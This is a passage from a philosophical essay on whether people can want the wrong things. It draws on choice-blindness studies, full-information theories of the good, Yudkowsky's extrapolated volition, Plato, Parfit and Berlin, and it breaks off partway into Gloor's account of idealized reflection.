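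None of this quite shows that people misread what they now want. The results are stronger evidence that people can't be trusted to explain their choices. In the face experiment, people were wrong about which picture they had chosen and, in some cases, about why. But someone who holds the substituted picture and calls the woman in it attractive may be telling the truth about their current feelings.

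### Whether people really fail to notice

Participants might have noticed the switch and said nothing. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that the interviews afterwards ruled this out, but two papers from 2025 weaken his claim.

*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants were more likely to say they had the wrong item when cues made the experimenter seem less competent. Perhaps some people notice the switch but are too polite to mention it. Others may suspect a mistake and assume it is their own, which is not unreasonable when a competent-looking researcher hands them a picture and says they chose it.

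*Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that participants' pupils widened on switched trials whether or not they reported anything, and concludes that they had detected the switch but were hesitant to say so. It also finds that the size of the effect depends heavily on details of the experiment, such as how easily people can tell the items apart. The pupil measurements alone don't justify the paper's conclusion, because a pupil may widen at something unexpected without the person being able to say what it was, and someone in that state has not knowingly kept quiet. But the paper does make it unsafe to assume that every unreported switch went unnoticed.

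### A misread want or no settled want

If some participants really did accept the opposite of what they had said, they may have lost track of a settled preference, or they may have had none and made up an answer each time someone asked.

The idea that people construct preferences when asked for them owes much to the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. In experiments published in the early 1970s, they presented people with two bets, one offering a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. If they had a settled preference, at least one of these answers failed to reflect it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's work suggests that people often had no such preference, and that choosing and pricing led them to give weight to different features of the bets.

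Hall and colleagues resist saying this about moral attitudes. It would mean that half of Swedes have no articulated views on the most visible moral issues of the day, and it would discredit much survey research. Those consequences are awkward, but they aren't evidence that the attitudes were settled. Hall and colleagues also point out that being easily swayed on a hard question can be a sign of openness.

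People may also have had a settled preference that the experiment changed. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites several studies in which people liked an option more after choosing it. That effect may be smaller than it looks. *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* compares three kinds of experiment. When people rated items, chose between them and rated them again, the ratings shifted by 0.38 on the measure used. When they gave both ratings before choosing, the ratings still appeared to shift by 0.11, which the choice could not have caused and which the paper attributes to a statistical flaw in the method. When people chose between hidden items, so that their preferences could not guide them, the shift was only 0.07. The paper argues that much of the change happens before people choose, as they reconsider what each option is worth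 to them. The ratings can't show whether they are discovering a preference or constructing one.

Better evidence would have to be collected both before and after the switch. The Lund experiments on faces and moral opinions took only one answer to each question before changing that answer. An experimenter could instead ask the same question several times over some weeks, sometimes asking for a choice and sometimes for a rating or a price. A person would probably have a settled preference if her answers agreed, but probably not if they changed with the method.

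After the switch, the experimenter could let her choose again in private, with nobody asking for reasons. If she went back to answers that had been steady before the switch, she had misreported a want she still had. If she kept to the new answer for weeks, the switch had probably changed what she wanted. A comparison group would have to answer the same questions without a switch, because people sometimes change their answers anyway. Pupil measurements would help only if they predicted her later choice, since otherwise they may show that she remembered a face, not that she still preferred it.

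Nobody can put Katherine through such a trial, but she can ask whether her reactions stay consistent over many months, whether she is tired or rested, and when no one is pressing her for an answer. Lawlor observes that someone who never decides will eventually feel pressure to describe a want that fits what she did, such as "I wanted it, but not enough". That description might be true, or she might have invented it, as people invented reasons for choosing faces they had not picked. If Katherine's reactions never formed a pattern, her values on this point may be under-defined, meaning that the facts about her don't settle what they are, in which case she had no want to misread.

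## The view that the test is what one would want if better informed

A person can read her own wants correctly and still suspect that some of them would not survive a closer look at what they are for. Many philosophers think this is the right thing to worry about. Their view has this general form:

*X is good for A if and only if A, fully informed and reasoning well, would want X for A as she actually is.*

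Philosophers call views of this kind full-information theories. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives two cases that make them appealing. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. Someone else has no desire to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. In both cases, the person's current desires are a poor guide to what would be good for them.

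A moral realist could also accept the formula, if she thought well-informed people notice what is good. Full-information theorists usually make the stronger claim that X is good for a person because she would want it if she were better informed, so nothing has to be valuable independently of what people want.

Followers of Hume find it hard to count unstable ends as errors. The main attraction of the full-information view is that its supporters can do so without becoming realists. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view at length and gives several examples. Denny knows that $10,000 would save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he vividly imagined what saving those lives means, he would want to give the money away. Betty feels strongly about a cause, but would reject the feeling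 if she knew that it came from a desire to impress a friend. Each seems to be making a mistake by standards they would accept, even though Denny has all his facts right and Betty is wrong only about herself.

### Brandt's and Railton's versions

The idea has a long history. John Stuart Mill thought that if someone knows two options well and, moral considerations aside, prefers one, that option will do more for her well-being. Henry Sidgwick held that what is desirable is what a person would desire if she could perfectly forecast, emotionally as well as intellectually, what having it would be like.

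Richard Brandt turned this view into a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible, and a desire counts as rational if it survives. Brandt wanted the procedure to be free of value judgements, so nobody may praise or scold the person during it. The student who wants a doctor's social standing would think repeatedly about how quickly admiration fades and how little her colleagues enjoy it. If she still wanted the standing afterwards, Brandt would call her desire rational.

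Brandt required only the information available in the person's own day, so *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) doesn't treat his theory as quite a full-information account. Other philosophers required full information, which created a difficulty. Suppose an uneducated labourer's fully informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. That self might want to spend the evening on a hard problem, but it doesn't follow that this would be good for the labourer, who couldn't understand the problem.

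Peter Railton answered in 1986 by asking instead what the informed self would want the actual self to want or pursue, given the actual self's situation. The informed mathematician can see that the labourer would enjoy something else more. Railton's question also gives better results about learning. If the confident thinker knew everything, she would not want to consult a historian about her moral theory, but she might very much want her actual self to consult one before binding the endowment.

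Railton also required that a person's good not be "intolerably alienating" to her, meaning that it must be able to engage her. He thought advice from a better-informed version of herself would meet this condition, since it starts from her own motives.

### Extrapolating the wishes of humanity

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes the most ambitious use of the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, asked what goal people should give an AI system far more intelligent than they are. He proposed that the system should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that.

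Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what a person wants in this sense his volition. Fred's only mistake here is a false belief about where the diamond is. Yudkowsky then imagines that Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. In this case he corrects Fred by appealing to Fred's own wish to be a different kind of person, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns his craving.

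Yudkowsky asks what humanity as a whole would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI system should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and people's wishes about how to carry out the extrapolation also count. He means the result as a starting point, so the system should replace the procedure if that is humanity's extrapolated wish.

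Yudkowsky named three ways in which a volition might be hard to find. A volition has *spread* if it is unpredictable, for example if there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. It has *muddle* if it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with it if the distance were short, but would find it incomprehensible if the distance were long.

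Yudkowsky suggested trusting the wishes of our remote future selves more when they would forbid something than when they would demand it. Suppose it is 80 per cent likely that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the same essay he doubted whether such rules belonged in the starting design, because they might make the designers' bad choices harder to undo.

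Between friends he recommends much more restraint. A helpful person should extrapolate only as far as her friend would readily agree, because people are bad at this kind of prediction and too inclined to interfere in others' lives for those others' own good. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. By this rule, a friend of the believer may tell her what she seems to have overlooked, but may not overrule her by appealing to a wiser version of herself that she doesn't recognise.

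When people asked why anyone should care about extrapolated volitions, Yudkowsky replied that whatever they would rather care about is also a product of human thought, so the extrapolation already includes it. If some chain of moral reasoning would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind, the procedure would find it. This should satisfy people who think that moral truth would move us if we understood it, but not a realist who thinks that all of humanity might reflect well and still be wrong about morality.

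### Whether one mind could compare the lives

All these proposals assume that one person could take in everything relevant and then state a preference. Rosati describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of one's possible lives. It would have to include how things look to the woman who chose the religious life and how they would look to her after each of the secular lives she might have led. Rosati doubts that such a view is possible.

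Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, explains why by contrasting two choices. Someone can taste licorice and peach ice cream and compare them, because eating licorice doesn't change the tastes she judges with. But to fully appreciate either a life of sympathetic attention to others or a life of resolute obtuseness, she would normally have to be a particular sort of person already. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely each time that she would have no settled character with which to prefer one.

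Sobel had made a similar objection with the example of first kisses. A person can't find out what each of her possible first kisses would be like by trying them all, because only one can be her first. Sobel considers a possible repair in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994).

The adviser would live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But a woman who remembers both an untroubled faith and several ways of losing it no longer sees that faith as an untroubled believer does. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general complaint that the limits these theories remove are fundamental in shaping our capacity to value anything.

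Norlin points out that Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to difficulties, not that one is impossible. He also suggests a more modest theory, in which the adviser knows everything the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept it. This theory would help with many ordinary choices, but it would help the believer less, because what she can appreciate about a life without God may depend on whether she still believes.

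Rosati asks why the actual person should listen to the adviser, even if the adviser could exist. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, and that empathy makes the adviser want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy herself, she may care as little about the adviser's wish as someone who hates chocolate cares what an imaginary chocolate-lover would order for dessert.

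Sobel replies that people are not usually alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask local people which restaurants are good, and only a very strange visitor would refuse to ask because the resulting desires might seem alien. That is true, but the visitor wants a good meal both before and after she asks, whereas Rosati's objection concerns information that changes what a person cares about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, offers a reply that fits such cases better. He counts a person's ideals about what kind of person to be among her present motives. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, the empathetic adviser's advice reflects one of her present motives. If she has no such ideal, Rosati's objection still applies.

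### Why improved wants should count

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked a more basic question, which is why a person's wants should be improved before they count. Sobel, replying in 2009, explains the question with Enoch's example of a watch. It makes sense to check the battery before trusting a watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and there would be no point in checking the battery. Full-information theorists hold that a person's wants make things good for her. Enoch therefore thinks they have no good reason to improve those wants first, unless they secretly believe in a right answer that better wants would track.

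He considers the reply that improved wants give more plausible results. He objects that many theories could match our judgements about what is good for people, and he wants a further reason to believe this one. He exempts theorists who admit that ordinary talk about value assumes realism and offer their theory as a replacement for it.

Sobel thinks we should look to a person's informed wants because they are more truly for the thing itself. Someone who wants a thing because she misunderstands it wants it as she falsely imagines it to be, and knowing what it is like corrects this. His reason has nothing to do with right answers about value. He compares a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, so that she gets an accurate impression of each. They can do this without any opinion about which flavour she ought to prefer.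 He adds that full information would be a strange way to get results chosen in advance, since critics constantly complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want.

Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the dispute has continued. Sobel's reason seems good but limited. It explains why the woman with the high-school sweetheart should find out what he is like. But many theorists also want the improved self to be calm, consistent or empathetic, and these qualities do more than give her an accurate view of her options. Someone has to judge that people see more truly when calm than when angry, or that consistency matters more than the wants she would give up for it. These are value judgements, and we were meant to use the theory to work out which value judgements to trust.

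### Carlsmith on hypothetical selves

Carlsmith develops this worry further than anyone discussed so far, although the view he criticises has been something like his own best guess. He begins with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its programmers wrote that goal in a particular place in its design, so they can give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence and be sure that they have not changed its values. But this also means that they can read Clippy's values off the design, and don't need a theory of improved selves to find them.

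People's beliefs, feelings and habits of thought are tangled together, and the theorist's procedure for improving them is supposed to produce a coherent set of values. None of them can be held fixed during the process. Brainwashing could also produce coherent values, so the theorist has to say what makes her procedure better.

Carlsmith imagines that he would need a brain the size of a galaxy to be fully informed, and he calls this version of himself galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that Carlsmith can't understand its appeal in his present state. Carlsmith could create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. If the test is what Carlsmith would want with full information,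 this may be true, but to Carlsmith as he is now, galaxy Joe might as well be an alien.

A more ordinary case is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and that she would then be glad she had read it. She could see this as discovering a better way of life or as a kind of brainwashing. Asking whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content doesn't seem to settle which it is. People become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The novel may work only because of what is in it, and it could still be brainwashing.

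Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure. The first is to look for one that is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes, and full information is the obvious candidate. He finds this appealing because someone who knew everything would have nothing more to learn before making up her mind. But if Hume was right that we can't work out what to want for its own sake from facts alone, then knowing all the facts won't be enough. Galaxy Joe would still have to settle conflicts between his wants, and someone would have to specify how.

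Alternatively, the theorist might let each person's present attitudes determine the procedure. But those attitudes may conflict about which procedure to use, and then they can't settle the question, just as a group that can't agree on a voting system can't choose one by voting. This approach also privileges some wants without explanation. Carlsmith's Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't have it. Most of us want her wish to prevail over the desire, but the theorist needs an argument that desires about desires should take priority. Worse, nobody could be wrong about how to reflect, so a person who preferred to fix her beliefs early and never learn anything more would be right by definition.

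Carlsmith's third option is to test a person's choice by whether she would still make it if she were wiser. This is circular, since the question was what counts as wiser. Requiring the improved self to approve of how she was improved doesn't help, because someone brainwashed into making paperclips would probably describe the brainwashing as enlightenment. Adding more checks doesn't help either. If ten copies of a person think about every step for a thousand years, she can still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or why nobody checked the copies' work.

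Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person unless she grants it. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend is mistaken about his situation. If he would become such a person under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. He can reject that self and the parts of him that would lead there. For Carlsmith, hypothetical selves are possible advisers, and a person partly creates her values by choosing which of them to trust.

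He still thinks some choices are better than others. People can choose the wrong means to their ends. He also thinks devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake, because hardly any version of himself that he could take seriously would want that, even if those versions disagreed about much else.

Carlsmith's conclusion makes it harder to say that someone has a mistaken end. Suppose the confident thinker learns that a better-informed version of herself would abandon her moral theory, and she replies that this version has no authority over her. Carlsmith can't say that she has overlooked anything, but he can ask whether she would have trusted that version if it had agreed with her. If so, she is at fault by her own standards, because she is rejecting a test she otherwise accepts in order to keep a theory she likes.

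### Reading the same arguments in a different order

Carlsmith also worries that a person's values could depend on the order in which she learns things, even if she eventually learns everything. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, had earlier objected that different ways of representing the same facts may have different effects on what a person wants. Loeb (1995) thinks Brandt's theory fails for a similar reason, because a want that depends on how the information was presented need not be an improvement. He allows that Railton's theory does better here, but only by idealizing so much that it loses the connection with the person's own motives. He objects to the whole approach because it asks what information would *cause* a person to want, and he recommends giving it up.

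Choices can have the same effect as information. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses people whose view of marriage depends on whether they marry. One person would prefer whichever life she chose. Another would be dissatisfied either way. If she married, she would have high standards and her marriage would fall short of them. If she stayed single, she would have lower standards and wish she were married. Neither person has a stable standpoint from which to judge which life is better for her.

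To see how order alone could matter, suppose Marta has some savings. She thinks her brother, whose shop is failing, comes before strangers, but that strangers in greater need also have a real claim on her. She is going to read two essays. The first argues that because it would be wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, and a child's distance makes no difference, people should help whoever needs it most. It treats special concern for relatives as a bias. The second argues that loving particular people is most of what makes life worth living, and that we should reject any principle that requires us to treat a brother like a stranger.

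Each essay affects both Marta's opinion and her idea of what makes a good argument. If she starts with the first essay, she learns to distrust her attachments, and the second then looks like an excuse for selfishness. If she starts with the second, she learns to distrust principles that conflict with love, and the first then looks like a clever argument for a conclusion no decent sister would accept.

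A simple model shows how much the order in which she reads the two essays could affect her final view. Suppose she starts at 50 on a scale from 0, where only her brother counts, to 100, where he counts no more than anyone else. Suppose also that the first essay moves her halfway to its conclusion and, because it also shapes what she trusts, the second moves her only a tenth of the way to its own. If she reads the argument for strangers first, she goes from 50 to 75 and then back to 67.5. If she reads it second, she goes from 50 to 25 and then up to 32.5.

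Rereading does not make the two results converge. If Marta keeps alternating between the essays and keeps trusting the kind of argument she met first, she ends up moving between about 82 and 91 in the first case and between about 9 and 18 in the second. These numbers are invented, and real people may be less stubborn. But the model contains no false beliefs or errors of logic, and Marta has read the same things in both cases. In each case, she can also look back later and approve of how she got there.

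A full-information theorist may hope that with more essays and more experience, the order would stop mattering, as it does when testers vary the order of the ice creams. Nobody knows whether reflection on values generally works this way. Yudkowsky was willing to accept several possible endpoints for humanity, each the best by its own standard, as long as all of them were good places to live. Carlsmith thinks a person's possible selves may agree about some things even if they never agree about everything.

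One argument for trusting reflection anyway is that Marta has nothing to lose. If all good procedures lead to the same answer, she gains by finding it, and if they don't, no outcome is better than another. In a reply to Carlsmith, Lukas Gloor objected that this reasoning suits people whose values are still open, but that someone with firm convictions could lose something she thinks worth fighting for, in exchange for a partly arbitrary result.

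Neither outcome shows that Marta's starting values were mistaken. She will say they were if she ends up near 90, because she once put her brother ahead of people in greater need, and also if she ends up near 10, because she once thought of strangers as competing with him. This agreement is weak evidence that she was wrong, since each later Marta would rather she had kept her original compromise than adopted the other's view.

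The two readings could still reveal a narrower mistake. Suppose Marta also wanted her brother to be visibly grateful for her help, and lost that wish in both orders. She would have some reason to call the wish unstable, because losing it did not depend on which author she read first. Her values may be under-defined on how much strangers should count. She could still prefer one order to the other, for instance because she read the second essay during a quarrel with her brother and doesn't trust the mood she was in, but she would be making that judgement with the values she already has.

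## The view that wants answer to a standard outside the person

Nothing in Marta's psychology favours either of the two outlooks she could end up with. A moral realist can still say that one of them is right about what she owes to strangers, or that both are wrong, because on the realist's view her final wants can be correct or mistaken by a standard outside her.

### Plato on what tyrants want

An early argument for this view appears in Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates argues with Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric who admires orators because, like tyrants, they can kill, rob or exile anyone they please. Socrates answers that orators and tyrants do what seems best to them but nothing that they want, a claim Polus finds absurd.

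Socrates argues that when people do one thing for the sake of another, they want the second thing, not the first. Someone who takes an unpleasant medicine wants to be healthy, not to drink the medicine, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wants the money. Socrates says that acts like walking and sitting are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that people do them for the sake of some good. The same is true of killing and exiling, because a tyrant who kills a rival thinks he will be better off. If the killing makes him worse off, he has done what seemed best to him but not what he wanted.

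"Good" here means good for the person who acts, so Polus could accept all this and still think that most tyrants do very well for themselves. His example is Archelaus, who became king of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old half-brother. Socrates replies that injustice is the greatest of evils for the person who commits it, which would mean that Archelaus ruined his own life to get the throne.

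Archelaus wants his relatives dead because he believes it will benefit him, and he is mistaken about what a benefit is. This differs from relying on a false premise, because he could know every ordinary fact about his situation, enjoy being king until he died, and still be wrong.

Barney's *Plato on the Desire for the Good* explains the argument with an example from the philosopher Gerasimos Santas. A diner wants pepper but reaches for the salt by mistake. Pepper is the intended object of his action, and salt is the actual object. A friend who sees the mistake might well say, "You don't really want that!" Socrates is telling the tyrant much the same thing.

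The comparison is weakest on the point Socrates most needs, that Archelaus wants something other than what he got. The diner can report that he wants pepper, and he will admit his mistake as soon as he tastes the food. Archelaus gets the throne he sought and likes it. To make him resemble the diner, Socrates has to credit him with a want for something he has never asked for and would not recognise if he saw it. Barney notes that the tyrant may have many connected false beliefs about value and would strongly resist correction, though she thinks Plato sees the same kind of mistake in both men. An anti-realist will object that there is a plain fact about which shaker holds the pepper, whereas the existence of such facts about value is in dispute.

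Someone who makes the diner's kind of mistake may still want what he goes for. Barney cites an objection by Kevin McTighe and Gregory Vlastos that uses the story of Oedipus, who wants to marry Queen Jocasta and doesn't know that she is his mother. In some contexts it is correct and informative to say that he wants to marry his mother, though he would be horrified to hear it. In the same way, Archelaus may want to do something that is bad for him.

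Barney also finds an ambiguity at the step where Polus agrees that, if an act is not good for the tyrant, he does not want it. Archelaus could accept this as a description of how he forms his wants, since he would not want a rival dead if he thought the death would hurt him. Socrates needs it to mean that a want Archelaus already has does not count as one if the act will harm him, whatever he believes. Polus hesitates here, and Socrates has to press him for an answer. A further difficulty is that, if the tyrant does not want to kill, something else must make him do it. Plato answers that the tyrant does what seems best to him, but this "seeming best" then does everything a desire does.

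### Pain on a future Tuesday

Modern realists can avoid these difficulties by granting that people want what they pursue and claiming only that some of it is not worth wanting. In a famous example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future except Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone, but he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday.

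The man has no false beliefs that could explain this preference. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name on a conventional calendar. Derek Parfit concludes that the man is irrational, because he prefers agony only because it will happen on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it.

The example challenges the views discussed so far. Hume's rule gives no grounds for correcting the preference, which doesn't rest on a false belief. Nor do full-information theories, if we suppose that the man has vividly imagined the operation and still prefers it. Anyone who thinks he is making a mistake seems to rely on a further standard, by which agony counts against a choice whatever day it falls on.

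An anti-realist might answer that the man is wrong by the standard of his own attitudes, because he will care about the pain once it is Tuesday. But she then has to explain why a concern he doesn't yet have should guide him now. *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring* (Shemmer, 2019) addresses this problem of why future agony gives a reason to someone who is currently indifferent to it. A person's later wants don't always seem to count. The believer, for example, regards a future wish to give up her faith as a danger to guard against.

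Sharon Street defended Parfit's man in a 2009 paper. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that summarises and criticises her argument, she asks what he would be like in detail. Perhaps his preferences change at midnight. He then works against himself, because on other days he arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer and on Tuesdays he tries to undo the arrangement. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, and our discomfort may come from seeing that person mistreated.

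Or perhaps he is consistent and doesn't mind the pain on Tuesdays either. He may then resemble a Buddhist monk who stays detached from the pain of hot coals and so doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. Street imagines such a creature, called Indy, who is naturally indifferent to pain at regular intervals that happen to fall on Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped caring about pain. Once we picture him clearly, he seems very unlike us but no longer obviously irrational.

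The blog post objects that Street has changed the example, because Indy avoids suffering and just happens to be good at ignoring pain on Tuesdays. Parfit's point concerned someone who cares about the day itself. To separate the two cases, the post offers Indy a choice between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences. The first causes intense suffering on a Tuesday, but the operators convince Indy that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain. The second causes moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If Indy chooses the second, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the first, he no longer seems reasonable.

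This revised case brings back the sense that something is wrong with the man's preference. A defender of Street could reply that anyone who would choose the first session is even stranger than Indy, and that we should trust our reactions to him even less. If we do trust them, the realist still has a problem, because almost everyone who hears the story cares about suffering on every day of the week, and a quasi-realist who shares that attitude can call the man mistaken too. So the example is good evidence that we expect a person's wants to be more than informed and coherent, but weaker evidence for realism.

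Pain is also an unusually easy case. Most people feel sure that agony doesn't become acceptable because it falls on a particular day of the week. They are much less sure, and disagree much more, about whether a life of religious devotion is worth wanting for its own sake.

### Wanting the wrong thing and not really wanting it

Suppose a friend thinks the confident thinker should not bind the endowment to her moral theory. The friend might say "You want the wrong thing" or "You don't really want this." These are different claims and require different evidence.

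Suppose she most wants to do right, whatever that turns out to be, and her theory is false. Then the second remark is fair. She is like the diner, because she would agree that binding the endowment frustrates a want she already has. Now suppose that after so many years she wants her theory to prevail for its own sake. If there is a standard for what is worth wanting, the friend can still say that this isn't worth wanting. But he can't say that she doesn't really want it unless he adds a premise about what wanting is. Plato's premise is that everyone who wants anything is seeking what is really good.

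The best support for the premise comes from a passage in Plato's *Republic* that Barney discusses. Socrates observes that many people are content with what merely passes for just, but nobody is content with what merely passes for good. This is plausible, since a patient who learns that her treatment only seems to be helping will not be satisfied. Thomas Hobbes held that "good" is only the name each person gives to whatever he desires, which makes it hard to explain what the patient is worried about. Plato thought that people desire things because they take them to be good, and they can be mistaken about that.

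Barney uses the passage to defend a modest reading of Plato. On this reading, Archelaus wants his rivals dead in the everyday sense, but wanting is an attempt to get hold of something good, and his attempt fails. She compares it to making a prediction, which has to be capable of turning out false to count as a prediction. Chafets, in a dissertation on the *Gorgias* and the *Republic*, also takes Socrates to hold that the ultimate object of desire is a real thing in the world, whether or not people understand what it is.

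Some wants don't seem to fit the premise. Socrates says in the *Republic* that thirst is for drink, not for good drink. Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost* resolves to make evil his good. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that Satan, if asked what is good about evil, could still answer that he keeps his liberty by refusing to submit. Barney thinks Plato can treat such cases the same way. But if "good" covers anything a person could see in what she wants, the premise may mean only that people desire what they desire. Barney replies that it still implies something Hobbes denied, that a desire can succeed or fail at tracking what is valuable.

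Even this doesn't show that Archelaus is wrong about what he wants. As Barney acknowledges, Archelaus could agree that he wants a real benefit but insist that the benefit is how he feels, which he can't be wrong about for long. Socrates needs a separate argument that injustice is bad for Archelaus. If that argument succeeds, it already shows that Archelaus wants the wrong thing, and the claim that he doesn't really want it adds only a disputed theory of desire.

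### Berlin's warning

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, Isaiah Berlin argued that this extra claim is also dangerous. He starts with a person's harmless wish to be her own master. She notices that she can be a slave to her passions, so she divides herself into a higher self, which reasons and plans, and a lower self that the higher one should discipline. Others then identify the higher self with something larger than she is, such as a church or a state. Its leaders can now claim to know what she truly wills, even while she resists them.

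*A Third Concept of Liberty*, in the London Review of Books, shows that Isaiah Berlin's wording about the "real self" closely follows that of the philosopher Bernard Bosanquet. Bosanquet, who drew on the work of T. H. Green, used the idea approvingly, so Berlin did not invent the phrase as a caricature.

Berlin accepts that people may be blind to their own good, and that coercing them is sometimes justifiable for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objects to saying that they have therefore already chosen it. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses. Someone who uses force can then claim to be carrying out the victim's real will, and so deny that there is any force to justify. In a 1962 television interview, which appears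 on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, Berlin allowed that there can be good reasons to curtail freedom, but said that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom".

His warning also applies to full-information theorists if they treat an improved self's wishes as the actual person's wishes. It gives people who say "You don't really want this" a good reason to say exactly which of the person's own wants they mean. It doesn't show that full-information theories or realism are false, because a true claim can be dangerous when misused.

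### Being wrong and being overruled

A realist can accept all of Berlin's warning, because a person's mistake doesn't by itself give anyone else the right to overrule her. Berlin quotes John Stuart Mill's claim that the errors a person is likely to make against advice do less harm than letting others force her into what they think is good. Mill's argument assumes that people do make mistakes about how to live.

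The person who proposes to intervene may also be wrong. Carlsmith, in an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, thinks the strongest objection to moral realism is that it leaves people without the right kind of access to moral facts, though he adds that similar problems arise for mathematics. If realism is true, a friend who wants to stop the believer from protecting her faith is no more guaranteed to see those facts than she is. Some goods may also lose their value when someone imposes them, as with a life of devotion, which would hardly count as devotion if a person lived it only because she was forced to.

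Realists have to give up one argument against coercion. As Berlin explains it, Kant held that all values come from people's free choices, so there is no higher value than the individual that could justify coercing anyone. Realists can still say that being able to run one's own life is one of the things that matter whatever anyone thinks, but they then have to weigh it against the harm a mistaken person may do to herself, which will sometimes be greater.

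Lewis thought the real danger lay in giving up belief in objective value. Without that belief, he argued, all rule becomes tyranny, because only a law that binds rulers and ruled alike can stop rulers from moulding people to suit themselves. He compared a teacher who believes in such a law to an old bird teaching a young one to fly, and a teacher who doesn't to a poultry-keeper. Carlsmith takes up the argument because whoever builds very powerful AI systems might be able to shape the values of later generations. He grants that realism could offer a kind of authority for doing this that anti-realists find harder to claim. But the rulers Berlin feared also claimed that authority, and their belief in a common standard did not stop them from coercing people.

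It can also be right to overrule someone who isn't mistaken about what they want. Anyone who could have stopped Archelaus from drowning the boy should have done so to save the boy's life. They wouldn't have needed to know whether Archelaus really wanted to drown him or whether it was good for Archelaus. The confident thinker's endowment also affects other people, so the trustees may have good grounds to refuse her request even if her values are beyond criticism.

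## The view that people partly decide what they want

On some questions about what to value, there may be nothing for Marta to find until she commits herself. Realists think there is a right answer to how much she should care about strangers, and full-information theorists hope that enough reflection would give her one, so both treat her as someone trying to find out what to value. Carlsmith suggested instead that people partly create their values by choosing which hypothetical selves to trust. Lukas Gloor develops this idea in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last post in a series defending moral anti-realism.

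### Two ways to reflect

Gloor asks what conditions would be best for working out one's values. He imagines a comfortable house by a lake, with unlimited time and an AI adviser that knows many schools of philosophy and tries not to take sides. He could talk to simulations of famous philosophers, or have a copy of his younger self read the same authors in a different order and see what it concluded. When he had finished, he would write down exactly what he valued, and that would count as his idealized values.

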